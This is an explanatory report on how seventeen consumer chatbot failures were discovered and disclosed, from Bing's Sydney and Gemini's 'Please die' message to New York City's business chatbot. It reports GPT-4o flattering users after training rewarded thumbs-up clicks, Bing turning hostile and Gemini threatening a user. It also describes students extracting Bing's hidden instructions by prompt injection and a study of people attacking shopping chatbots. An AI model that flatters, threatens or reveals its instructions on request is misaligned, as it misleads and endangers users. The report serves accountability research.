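# How consumer chatbot failures have come to light, and what that shows about disclosure

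## What counts as a failure, a discovery and a disclosure

Consumer chatbots are programs that answer the public in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are among the best known. Airlines, city governments and other organisations also run chatbots, often on another company's model. Since 2022 these programs have exposed private conversations, flattered people into bad decisions and insulted minorities, and families have blamed them in court for deaths. Each failure became known because somebody noticed it and somebody made it public, and those two steps can be months apart.

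In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who had described gun violence, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided not to, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). OpenAI said this was because the account did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Journal was first to report the ban, later that month, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), dated 21 February, includes OpenAI's confirmation.

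Telling an authority and telling the public are separate acts, and a company can do either without the other. In June, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to tell the police about a private customer's conversations, which the company could hardly have published.

### Failures, incidents and near misses

A failure here means a chatbot output, a design choice, a data exposure or a mishandled warning that harmed people or could have. The definition covers more than bad answers so that it includes the Tumbler Ridge case, where the complaint against OpenAI is mostly about what the company did with a warning.

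"Incident" is the narrower word, and most of the official and scholarly definitions attach to it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or in which someone alleges that it did. Some definitions add near misses, meaning events that could have harmed someone and did not. Three definitions matter most for chatbots:

- The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that human editors compile from news stories and other reports. Its rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out, admit any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a meaningful part.
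- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps "incident" for actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", and they put near misses there. Their list of harms takes in psychological harm, violations of rights and damage to property or communities.
- The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, this is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left this wording alone, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*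 confirms.

These definitions can classify the same exchange differently. In November 2024, a college student in Michigan was talking to Gemini about the problems of ageing adults when the chatbot produced a threatening message that included the words "Please die". The AI Incident Database lists the exchange as *Incident 845*. It might also qualify under the OECD definition, if the student's distress amounts to psychological harm. If it had happened in the EU, it would probably not have counted as a serious incident, because the database entry records no death, no serious injury to health and nothing else on the Act's list.

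The database also defines near harm more narrowly than the term suggests. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm but was broken by something outside the system. A bank clerk breaks the chain by stopping a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not count as near harm, because its safeguard worked as designed. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually only an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or be noticed.

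Applying the definitions takes judgement, as New York City's chatbot for business owners shows. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes answers that would have led businesses to break the law "if followed", for instance by taking a cut of employees' tips. On a strict reading, these answers are an issue or a hazard unless a business acted on them. Yet the AI Incident Database lists the chatbot as *Incident 714*, and the OECD's automated monitor also labels it an incident. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024) treats the harm as complete once users receive the wrong information, which nearly removes the OECD's own distinction between actual and plausible harm.

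Failures are also hard to count. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that a popular chatbot has millions of monthly users, so even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. The database can group such repeats as "variants" of one known incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say it is still unsettled whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. In the seventeen cases below, each faulty update, rule or setting counts as one failure, however many conversations it affected.

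Two more terms identify who is answerable. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. In the New York case, the database's editors name Microsoft and the city's technology office as alleged developers and the city government as deployer. The city also seems to fit the EU Act's definition of a provider, which includes any body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A person chatting at home is not a deployer under the Act, which exempts personal use, but the database's definition is loose enough to include an individual who uses a system intentionally. Separating the two roles helps show who knew about a failure, because a customer who complains to an airline about its chatbot has told the deployer, and the company that built the model may never hear of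 it.

### Four questions for every case

1. Who observed the failure first?
2. Who published it first?
3. What did the company already know?
4. How long did it take to acknowledge the failure?

The first observer is the person or body that first noticed the failure, whether or not they told anyone. In practice, this means the first to leave a record. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, were the first to document the New York chatbot's bad advice, in March 2024. The city had launched the chatbot the previous autumn, and a shopkeeper may well have noticed a wrong answer that winter and left no record of it.

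The first publisher is whoever first made the failure known to the public. Sometimes the first publisher is also the first observer, as in New York. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI observed the failure and the Wall Street Journal published it. A complaint through a company's own reporting form does not count as publication, because it tells only the company. It may also go unanswered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* how it sent OpenAI twenty reports of harmful content and got almost no response.

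Company knowledge is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence is in internal messages and logs. It tends to come out in pieces, some better supported than others. OpenAI has admitted that it identified and banned the Tumbler Ridge account. The Journal reported the staff debate. Plaintiffs in lawsuits covered by Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

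A company's knowledge can also be partial. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A claim about what the company knew therefore needs a date. In June 2025, OpenAI knew of one account and had judged it not dangerous enough to report, which is much less than knowing that an attack was coming.

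An acknowledgement is the first public statement by the company, or in New York's case the city, that the failure occurred. The time from publication to acknowledgement measures how quickly an organisation responds once outsiders know. The disclosure lag is the time from the day the company learned of the failure to the day the public did. The response time can be short even when the disclosure lag is long. OpenAI confirmed the Tumbler Ridge ban within days at most of the first report, after a disclosure lag of about eight months. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recorded that New York's mayor, Eric Adams, had conceded that the chatbot had problems by 2 April 2024, four days after the exposé. The disclosure lag there is unknown, because no public evidence shows when city officials first learned of the errors.

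An organisation can acknowledge a failure without fixing it or apologising for it. New York kept its chatbot online with a notice telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal advice. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to scrap it to save money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April 2026, about two months after the company had confirmed the ban.

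### Why the witnesses are so few

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, whereas thousands of readers can catch an error in a newspaper and compare copies. The only parties with a record of a chatbot's error are usually the user and the company that runs the service, plus the model's provider if it is a separate firm that keeps logs.

Users are often poorly placed to recognize or report a failure. Someone who asks a chatbot about the law because they do not know it cannot tell a false answer from a true one. Someone the chatbot has been flattering has little reason to complain. Teenagers may not want a parent to see the conversation, and when a user has died, relatives have to find the logs. Even an alert user sees only one conversation and cannot tell whether the failure is part of a pattern.

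The company could see the pattern, but it mainly finds the problems it looks for. Sidhu and colleagues write that automatic filters usually screen messages first, slower and more resource-intensive checks examine what the filters flag, and periodic log reviews look for problems the live filters missed. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure is about running cloud services, so it is only a loose guide to harmful conversations. Their broader point, that some harms are too diffuse for either the provider or the deployer to detect, applies better here. Such harms come to light only if the people affected speak up. Closer monitoring would catch more problems but would reduce users' privacy.

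Outsiders can look for failures by holding their own conversations with a chatbot. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-harm. They classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). A test like this is good evidence of what the chatbot will produce when asked, but not of how many real 13-year-olds ask or what they do with the answers.

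Some conversations are public. Grok posts replies publicly on X, where anyone can take a screenshot. The Michigan student's exchange with Gemini has a public link, so anyone can read the original. Sharing by link also carries a risk, and in one case below, ChatGPT conversations that people had shared this way turned up in search engines.

### The seventeen cases

The table groups the cases by the party that mattered most in revealing the failure or holding the evidence of it. The grouping is rough in places. Tumbler Ridge could equally go with the journalists' cases, but it is mainly of interest for what OpenAI had on file. Character.AI, which appears under the courts, makes companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal or emotional conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

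| Main party | Case | Date | Failure or alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Bing Chat | 2023 | Microsoft's search chatbot turned hostile or emotional in conversation |
| Users | Gemini's threat | 2024 | A student received a message that included "Please die" |
| Users | GPT-4o sycophancy | 2025 | An update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users |
| Users | Grok, first episode | May 2025 | Unrelated answers brought up "white genocide" in South Africa |
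| Users | Grok, second episode | July 2025 | The chatbot posted antisemitic messages |
| Journalists | New York City's business chatbot | 2024 | An official service gave businesses unlawful advice |
| Journalists | Searchable ChatGPT conversations | 2025 | Shared conversations appeared in search results |
| Journalists | Meta's chatbot rules | 2025 | Internal guidelines allowed romantic talk with children |
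| Journalists | Reports of delusions | 2025 | Users reportedly slid into false beliefs during long conversations |
| Outside researchers | ChatGPT and teenage personas | 2025 | Supposed 13-year-olds received dangerous advice |
| Outside researchers | Assistants misreporting news | 2025 | AI assistants garbled news stories or their sources |
| Outside researchers | Grok's sexualised images | 2025–26 | The chatbot made sexualised pictures of real people |
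| Courts and regulators | Air Canada | 2022–24 | The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares |
| Courts and regulators | Character.AI death lawsuit | 2024 | A mother sued over her teenage son's suicide |
| Courts and regulators | ChatGPT death lawsuit | 2025 | Parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide |
| The company | ChatGPT data leak | 2023 | A bug exposed some users' data to other users |
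| The company | Tumbler Ridge account | 2025–26 | OpenAI banned a future killer's account and did not tell the police |

These seventeen cases were chosen to cover every route by which a chatbot failure has reached the public, with enough on record about each to apply the four questions. They are not a random sample, so the fact that users brought five of them to light doesn't show what share of all failures users bring to light. All seventeen also became public, so the set leaves out any failure that only a user and a company saw and neither mentioned. Much larger collections have the same gap. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that draws on some 150,000 news articles a day, and says that the events the system detects are probably only a subset of those that occur.

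## Failures that users made public

Users revealed five of the seventeen failures by posting about them online. Their posts were good evidence that something had gone wrong, but much weaker evidence of why it had happened or how many other people it had affected. The public has mostly had to rely on what the company chose to explain about both points.

### Bing Chat, 2022–23

Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, and opened it first to a limited group of testers. Two students separately got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions, the rules that a company places ahead of every conversation. Kevin Liu of Stanford did it on 8 February, and Marvin von Hagen did it a day later by a different method, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).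 The second extraction made it more likely that the instructions were real, because a chatbot can make up a convincing document but is unlikely to make up the same one for two people who ask in different ways. The instructions gave the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and included an order to keep that name secret. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were genuine.

Other testers received bad responses to ordinary messages. One asked where the new Avatar film was showing, and the chatbot answered that it was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user disagreed, the chatbot called the user confused and rude and asked for an apology. Another user pointed out that the chatbot could not remember earlier conversations, and it replied with a long passage of despair. In *Bing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) collected both exchanges from Reddit on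 15 February.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots like these and decided to test the chatbot's limits himself. On the night of 14 February he talked with it for about two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide, and the replies moved on to stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus. For the last third of the conversation, the chatbot kept declaring its love for him. Roose (2023) described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* on 16 February, and the newspaper put the transcript on its website, according to Fortune (2023). Testers had already found and published the failure before the column made it famous.

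Roose had contacted Microsoft before publishing. GeekWire noted that the company posted an acknowledgement on the evening of 15 February, the night before his column appeared. In the post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or could respond in an unintended tone if a user provoked it. Microsoft also reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, so general approval was high in the same week that the hostile conversations were spreading.

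On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 a day, as TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* reported. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* again gave the reason that long sessions confused the model, and added that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit ruled out a conversation like Roose's, but it does not prove that length was the cause. After reading the leaked rules, Willison suspected instead that Microsoft had relied on written instructions and skipped the training on human feedback that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. Users had no way to test either explanation.

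The failure predated the launch. On 20 February Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to a complaint on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had posted it on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude to her. When she warned that she might report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." A second user on the forum wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

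Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot had produced the replies Gupta quoted, but they are credible. They resemble what testers saw in February, and Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Gupta also used the codename eleven weeks before the students extracted it. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives, as Willison (2023) recorded in a later update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

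Microsoft's disclosure lag was about twelve weeks if counted from Gupta's complaint, but it may have been only days if counted from when the product's managers understood the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that some complaints seemed to have escaped his team's review (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

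Her complaint also makes it hard to say who first made the behaviour public. It sat on a public forum for almost three months, but nobody outside seems to have paid attention until the same behaviour was already in the news. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but the Indian trial took place outside the lab and had already produced the evidence.

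### Gemini, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework with his sister Sumedha next to him. After about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly people, Gemini called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, then asked him to die. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the exchange to 13 November 2024. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy said that he had used the chatbot several times before without trouble, and that he slept badly for days after the message.

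Sumedha Reddy posted screenshots and a link to the Gemini conversation on Reddit, and asked whether anyone else had seen anything like it. The family had also reported the message to Google by the time Morales covered the story for the technology site Tom's Hardware in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*. CBS News then interviewed the siblings. Google had replied publicly by 18 November, no more than five days after the message. Nothing on record suggests that Google knew of this exchange before the family spoke up.

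Google gave two rather different public answers. It told CBS News that language models sometimes produce "non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar ones (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). The siblings said the message was more serious than that, and Sumedha Reddy said it could push a person who was alone and considering self-harm over the edge. In a statement on X, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said that this appeared to be an isolated incident and that it was working to disable further sharing or continuation of the conversation.

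Disabling the link might have spared other people from reading the message. It would also have taken away the family's best evidence, since a working link is much harder to dispute than a screenshot.

Neither statement included a cause, so outsiders could only speculate. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, asked Niusha Shafiabady, a computing academic, who suggested that the model had failed to answer the question and instead generated text that matched the negative theme of the conversation. Her suggestion is plausible but does not explain why other conversations about elder abuse end normally.

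Google's claim that the incident was isolated is equally hard to check. Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that some people who understood the technology theorized that this kind of thing happens all the time. The family could not settle the point from one conversation, but Google could have done so by searching its logs for similar messages and publishing the result.

### GPT-4o, April and May 2025

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, is the best documented of the five cases because the company published two accounts of it within days. These dates come from the second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

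- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: It completes the release.
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: Staff monitor early usage and feedback. By Sunday they can see that the model is not behaving as they expected, and late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
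- Later that week: It publishes a short explanation.
- Friday 2 May: It publishes the longer one.

OpenAI said that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ends by thanking everyone who had "spoken up about this". OpenAI had not announced the change because it expected it to be subtle, and its release notes had given little detail. A person who found ChatGPT unusually admiring that weekend could not easily tell whether the model had changed or the conversation had just gone that way, and the best available test was to compare experiences with other users.

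Users could not have worked out the cause, which was how OpenAI trains its updates. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

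Adding a signal to training can change which reply wins. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering one. The main signal scores the candid reply 8 and the flattering one 5, while the added signal, based on users' clicks, scores them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the candid reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, and training encourages flattery even though nobody decided to reward it.

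OpenAI believes that something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the April changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish the weights or an experiment that separated the effects, so the new signal is a likely contributor but perhaps not the whole cause.

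Before release, the company's offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared sets of questions without real users, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. But none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well in them.

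Some of OpenAI's expert testers, employees who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", reported that this one felt slightly off. Staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

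Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is a fair description of the decision. The warning before launch was too vague to show that OpenAI knew the update would flatter people. The only account of that warning is OpenAI's own, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers expressed it. The record supports the conclusion that the company was uneasy before 24 April and had a clear finding by 27 April. It explained the problem publicly within days of that finding.

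User feedback helped cause this failure as well as expose it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether somebody liked one reply, possibly seconds after reading it. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on this short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The people who complained publicly were judging the chatbot's behaviour more broadly, and some may well have clicked thumbs-up on flattering replies earlier in the week.

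The scale remains unclear. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users but did not say how many had talked to the updated model or acted on bad advice from it. It said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a use it had not treated as a priority.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to invite some users to try models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These announcements would help users notice and report failures, because users who know when a model changed have a reason to compare its answers from before and after.

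### Grok and public replies

The Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT conversations were private until somebody shared them, whereas Grok also replies in public on X. In May 2025, Grok gave answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July it made antisemitic posts.

A person who gets one irrelevant answer about South Africa in a private chat might dismiss it as a glitch. On X, people could also read Grok's replies to other users and see that the same subject kept coming up. Public replies also attract attention much faster, because the person who asked the question does not have to recognise the failure or report it. Thousands of other readers can do so, including reporters and members of the group that a message insults. A reader who doubts a screenshot can also look for the original post, unless somebody has deleted it.

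Public posts leave out whatever Grok wrote in private conversations over the same period. A subject that keeps turning up in unrelated answers suggests a common cause, such as a change to the chatbot's instructions. The posts cannot show who made the change or whether it was deliberate, but xAI has records that could.

### How far a screenshot can be trusted

A screenshot can mislead people without being edited. A reader commenting under Morales's article described a simpler method, in which the forger asks the chatbot to correct the typing errors in an abusive sentence and return only the corrected version, then takes a screenshot that leaves out the request. The chatbot did produce the words shown, but anyone who sees only the screenshot will wrongly conclude that it came up with the abuse itself.

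Cropping can also mislead unintentionally. Roose was pushing Bing to its limits when he asked about its shadow self, and Microsoft blamed some of the strange replies on provocation. His conversation shows what a determined person can draw out of a chatbot. The user who wanted to see a film was not trying to provoke anything, so that conversation shows what an ordinary customer might encounter. A screenshot of the last reply alone would hide this difference. The Times avoided the problem by posting the transcript of Roose's conversation, which ran to about 10,000 words.

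Willison at first thought the Avatar exchange looked like a prank. He decided it was probably real because it fitted other examples, the poster's comment history looked like that of a normal Reddit user, and Ben Thompson, a technology analyst he trusted, had seen similar behaviour. These checks are sensible, but consistency with other examples is weaker evidence once a story is popular, because hoaxers can copy the style.

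A shared link is better, but it can still be incomplete. Some readers suspected that the Reddys had edited the Gemini conversation or added a hidden instruction. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* judged the conversation probably legitimate, but pointed out that Gemini might have read something in an attached document that did not appear on the shared page. Google's statement largely settled the matter, because the company treated the message as a violation of its policies and did not suggest that the family had tampered with anything.

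Confirmation from the company settled most of these cases. Microsoft confirmed the leaked instructions, Google acknowledged the threatening message, and OpenAI confirmed the sycophancy. Microsoft never confirmed Gupta's complaint and declined to comment when Mollman asked about it, so the replies quoted in it remain credible but unverified.

### Organised user auditing

Researchers have tried to make these discoveries depend less on luck through user auditing, in which ordinary users deliberately test an AI system for harmful behaviour, often alongside experts. Companies have tried versions of it. Twitter offered a bounty in 2021 for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on bad ChatGPT outputs.

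The case for involving users is that they know things developers do not. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and found stereotypes of disabled people as sad, lonely and incapable. Deng and colleagues also watched 11 people test an image generator. One asked for a picture of an African man and his car, suspected bias in the objects shown with him, and checked by setting the scene in the United States and in Africa. Participants found it easier to spot problems in pictures of places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most drew on that experience only after the researchers told them to.

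Deng and colleagues then built a system that let users compare outputs, discuss one another's findings and verify them. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Ten industry practitioners who were shown the results found them useful. Von Hagen had done this kind of verification informally when he reproduced Liu's extraction of Bing's instructions. But the study was about images, which people can compare at a glance. A fault that appears only after two hours of conversation would take much longer to find and check.

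*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 71 people tried to make shopping chatbots misbehave, with and without AI assistants that suggested lines of attack, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. Some of the researchers work at the online marketplace eBay. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without the assistants and 14.2% with them. Participants also tried a wider range of attacks when they had help. However, the suggestions steered what some of them tried next, and participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes. This is a drawback because human judgement about what counts as harmful is the main reason to involve users.

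Park and colleagues list further limits of auditing. People can type an effectively endless range of things into a chatbot, so no fixed group of auditors can cover them all. Many organisations that adopt these models lack the people and time to test them rigorously. Auditors may also have to read or invent harmful material, which can be distressing.

Besides a list of failures, the four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the auditors had tried without finding a problem, and to rerun a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. A viral screenshot provides neither a record of unsuccessful attempts nor a way to rerun the attack. A link to the full conversation at least preserves the visible prompts, but a chatbot may answer them differently the next time.

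## Failures that journalists uncovered

Reporters uncovered four of the seventeen failures. They could do things that most users can't, such as asking a chatbot the same question many times, obtaining a company's internal rules, or finding people with similar stories who had never heard of each other. Their evidence of what the chatbots did was stronger than a screenshot, and in Meta's case it also showed what the company had allowed. But it was not much better than a screenshot at showing how many people were harmed.

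### New York City's business chatbot, 2024

The city's chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, and officials promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters tested it with questions that have a clear legal answer. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, which first appeared on 29 March 2024, includes these examples:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
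|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| Can a business take its workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Do any rules cover telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
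| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

The chatbot did not always give the same answer to the same question. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members separately asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A single screenshot could have captured either reply. If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the error on vouchers was unlikely to be a fluke. The test does not give an error rate for the chatbot as a whole, because the reporters chose the questions.

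The Markup also asked people who knew the field about the chatbot. Rosalind Black, the housing director at Legal Services NYC, ran her own test and got worse answers, including that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for restaurants and bars, said that a business owner had already alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen errors himself. So at least one user had noticed the failure before The Markup reported it, but the complaint had not become public. The chatbot's page also had a feedback form for inaccuracies, so the city may have received complaints too.

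Officials did not disclose the errors, if they knew of them. At a panel discussion that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said the chatbot had "garnered trust". He mentioned the Air Canada case, in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer, and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes his remarks from a recording that THE CITY later obtained.

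The city first responded to the exposé by saying that the chatbot was a pilot and had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. Microsoft declined to comment. Mayor Adams then conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), and said he had given the whole story to his staff so they could fix the problems. They began with a more prominent warning against treating the answers as professional advice, but when a reporter asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

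The following year, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers. When asked about business waste disposal, it first said it had no information, then answered the same question in detail. Users asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and gave 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The technology office argued that negative feedback came to only about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71% of ratings. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. The office's figure counts users who left no rating as satisfied, and the auditors' figure excludes them, although users with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

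The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The office claimed more than 95%, but the auditors recalculated the August figures using all the questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. Even at 95%, about 110 of those 2,200 questions would have got a poor answer. The office also said it had tested the chatbot for flaws, but it gave the auditors only a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which was too brief to show whether anyone had looked for wrong answers.

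The reporting eventually helped to end the service. A spokesperson told The Markup that a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the coverage and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. Mamdani, the new mayor, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026, some 22 months after the first article, the city had taken the chatbot down and left a notice saying that the "beta test has ended".

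### Searchable ChatGPT conversations, 2025

ChatGPT's Share button created a public link to a conversation. Anyone with the link could open the page, but a stranger was very unlikely to guess the address. Under the link was an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". If the user ticked it, search engines could index the page. Smaller, greyer text explained that the chat could then appear in web searches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*, which stressed that this was not a hack or a leak.

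Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations*, published on 30 July 2025, revealed that shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google search results. The magazine found nearly 4,500 of them by searching Google for part of the address that all shared conversations had in common. People had written about addiction, physical abuse and their sex lives. ChatGPT did not display their names, but some had included enough detail to identify themselves. Fast Company chose not to link to the conversations.

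Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, thought it was reasonable for users to misunderstand the box, though some commentators could not see how anyone had. "Discoverable" is jargon, and users had to know that a page can be public without being searchable to understand the explanation beneath it. Many people also tick any box that seems to be in their way. Hardly anyone sharing a chat with a friend wants it on Google, so a user could sensibly assume that the box meant something else.

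OpenAI declined to comment for the original article, then defended the label as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July, the day after publication, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reported that he called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and said OpenAI was working to remove the pages from search results. Google replied that publishers, not search engines, control which pages are public, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by Holburn (2025) in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. In the same article, Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, accused technology companies of trying things out on the population and waiting to see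 whether anybody complained.

Most of the difference between OpenAI's one day and New York's 22 months is probably because withdrawing a tick box is much easier than making a chatbot give correct legal advice. The disclosure lag is harder to work out. OpenAI always knew that ticked conversations would be searchable, because that was the purpose of the option, but there is no public record of when it realised that people were ticking the box by mistake. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* reports that OpenAI had introduced the option quietly earlier in 2025. Some conversations may therefore have been exposed for months.

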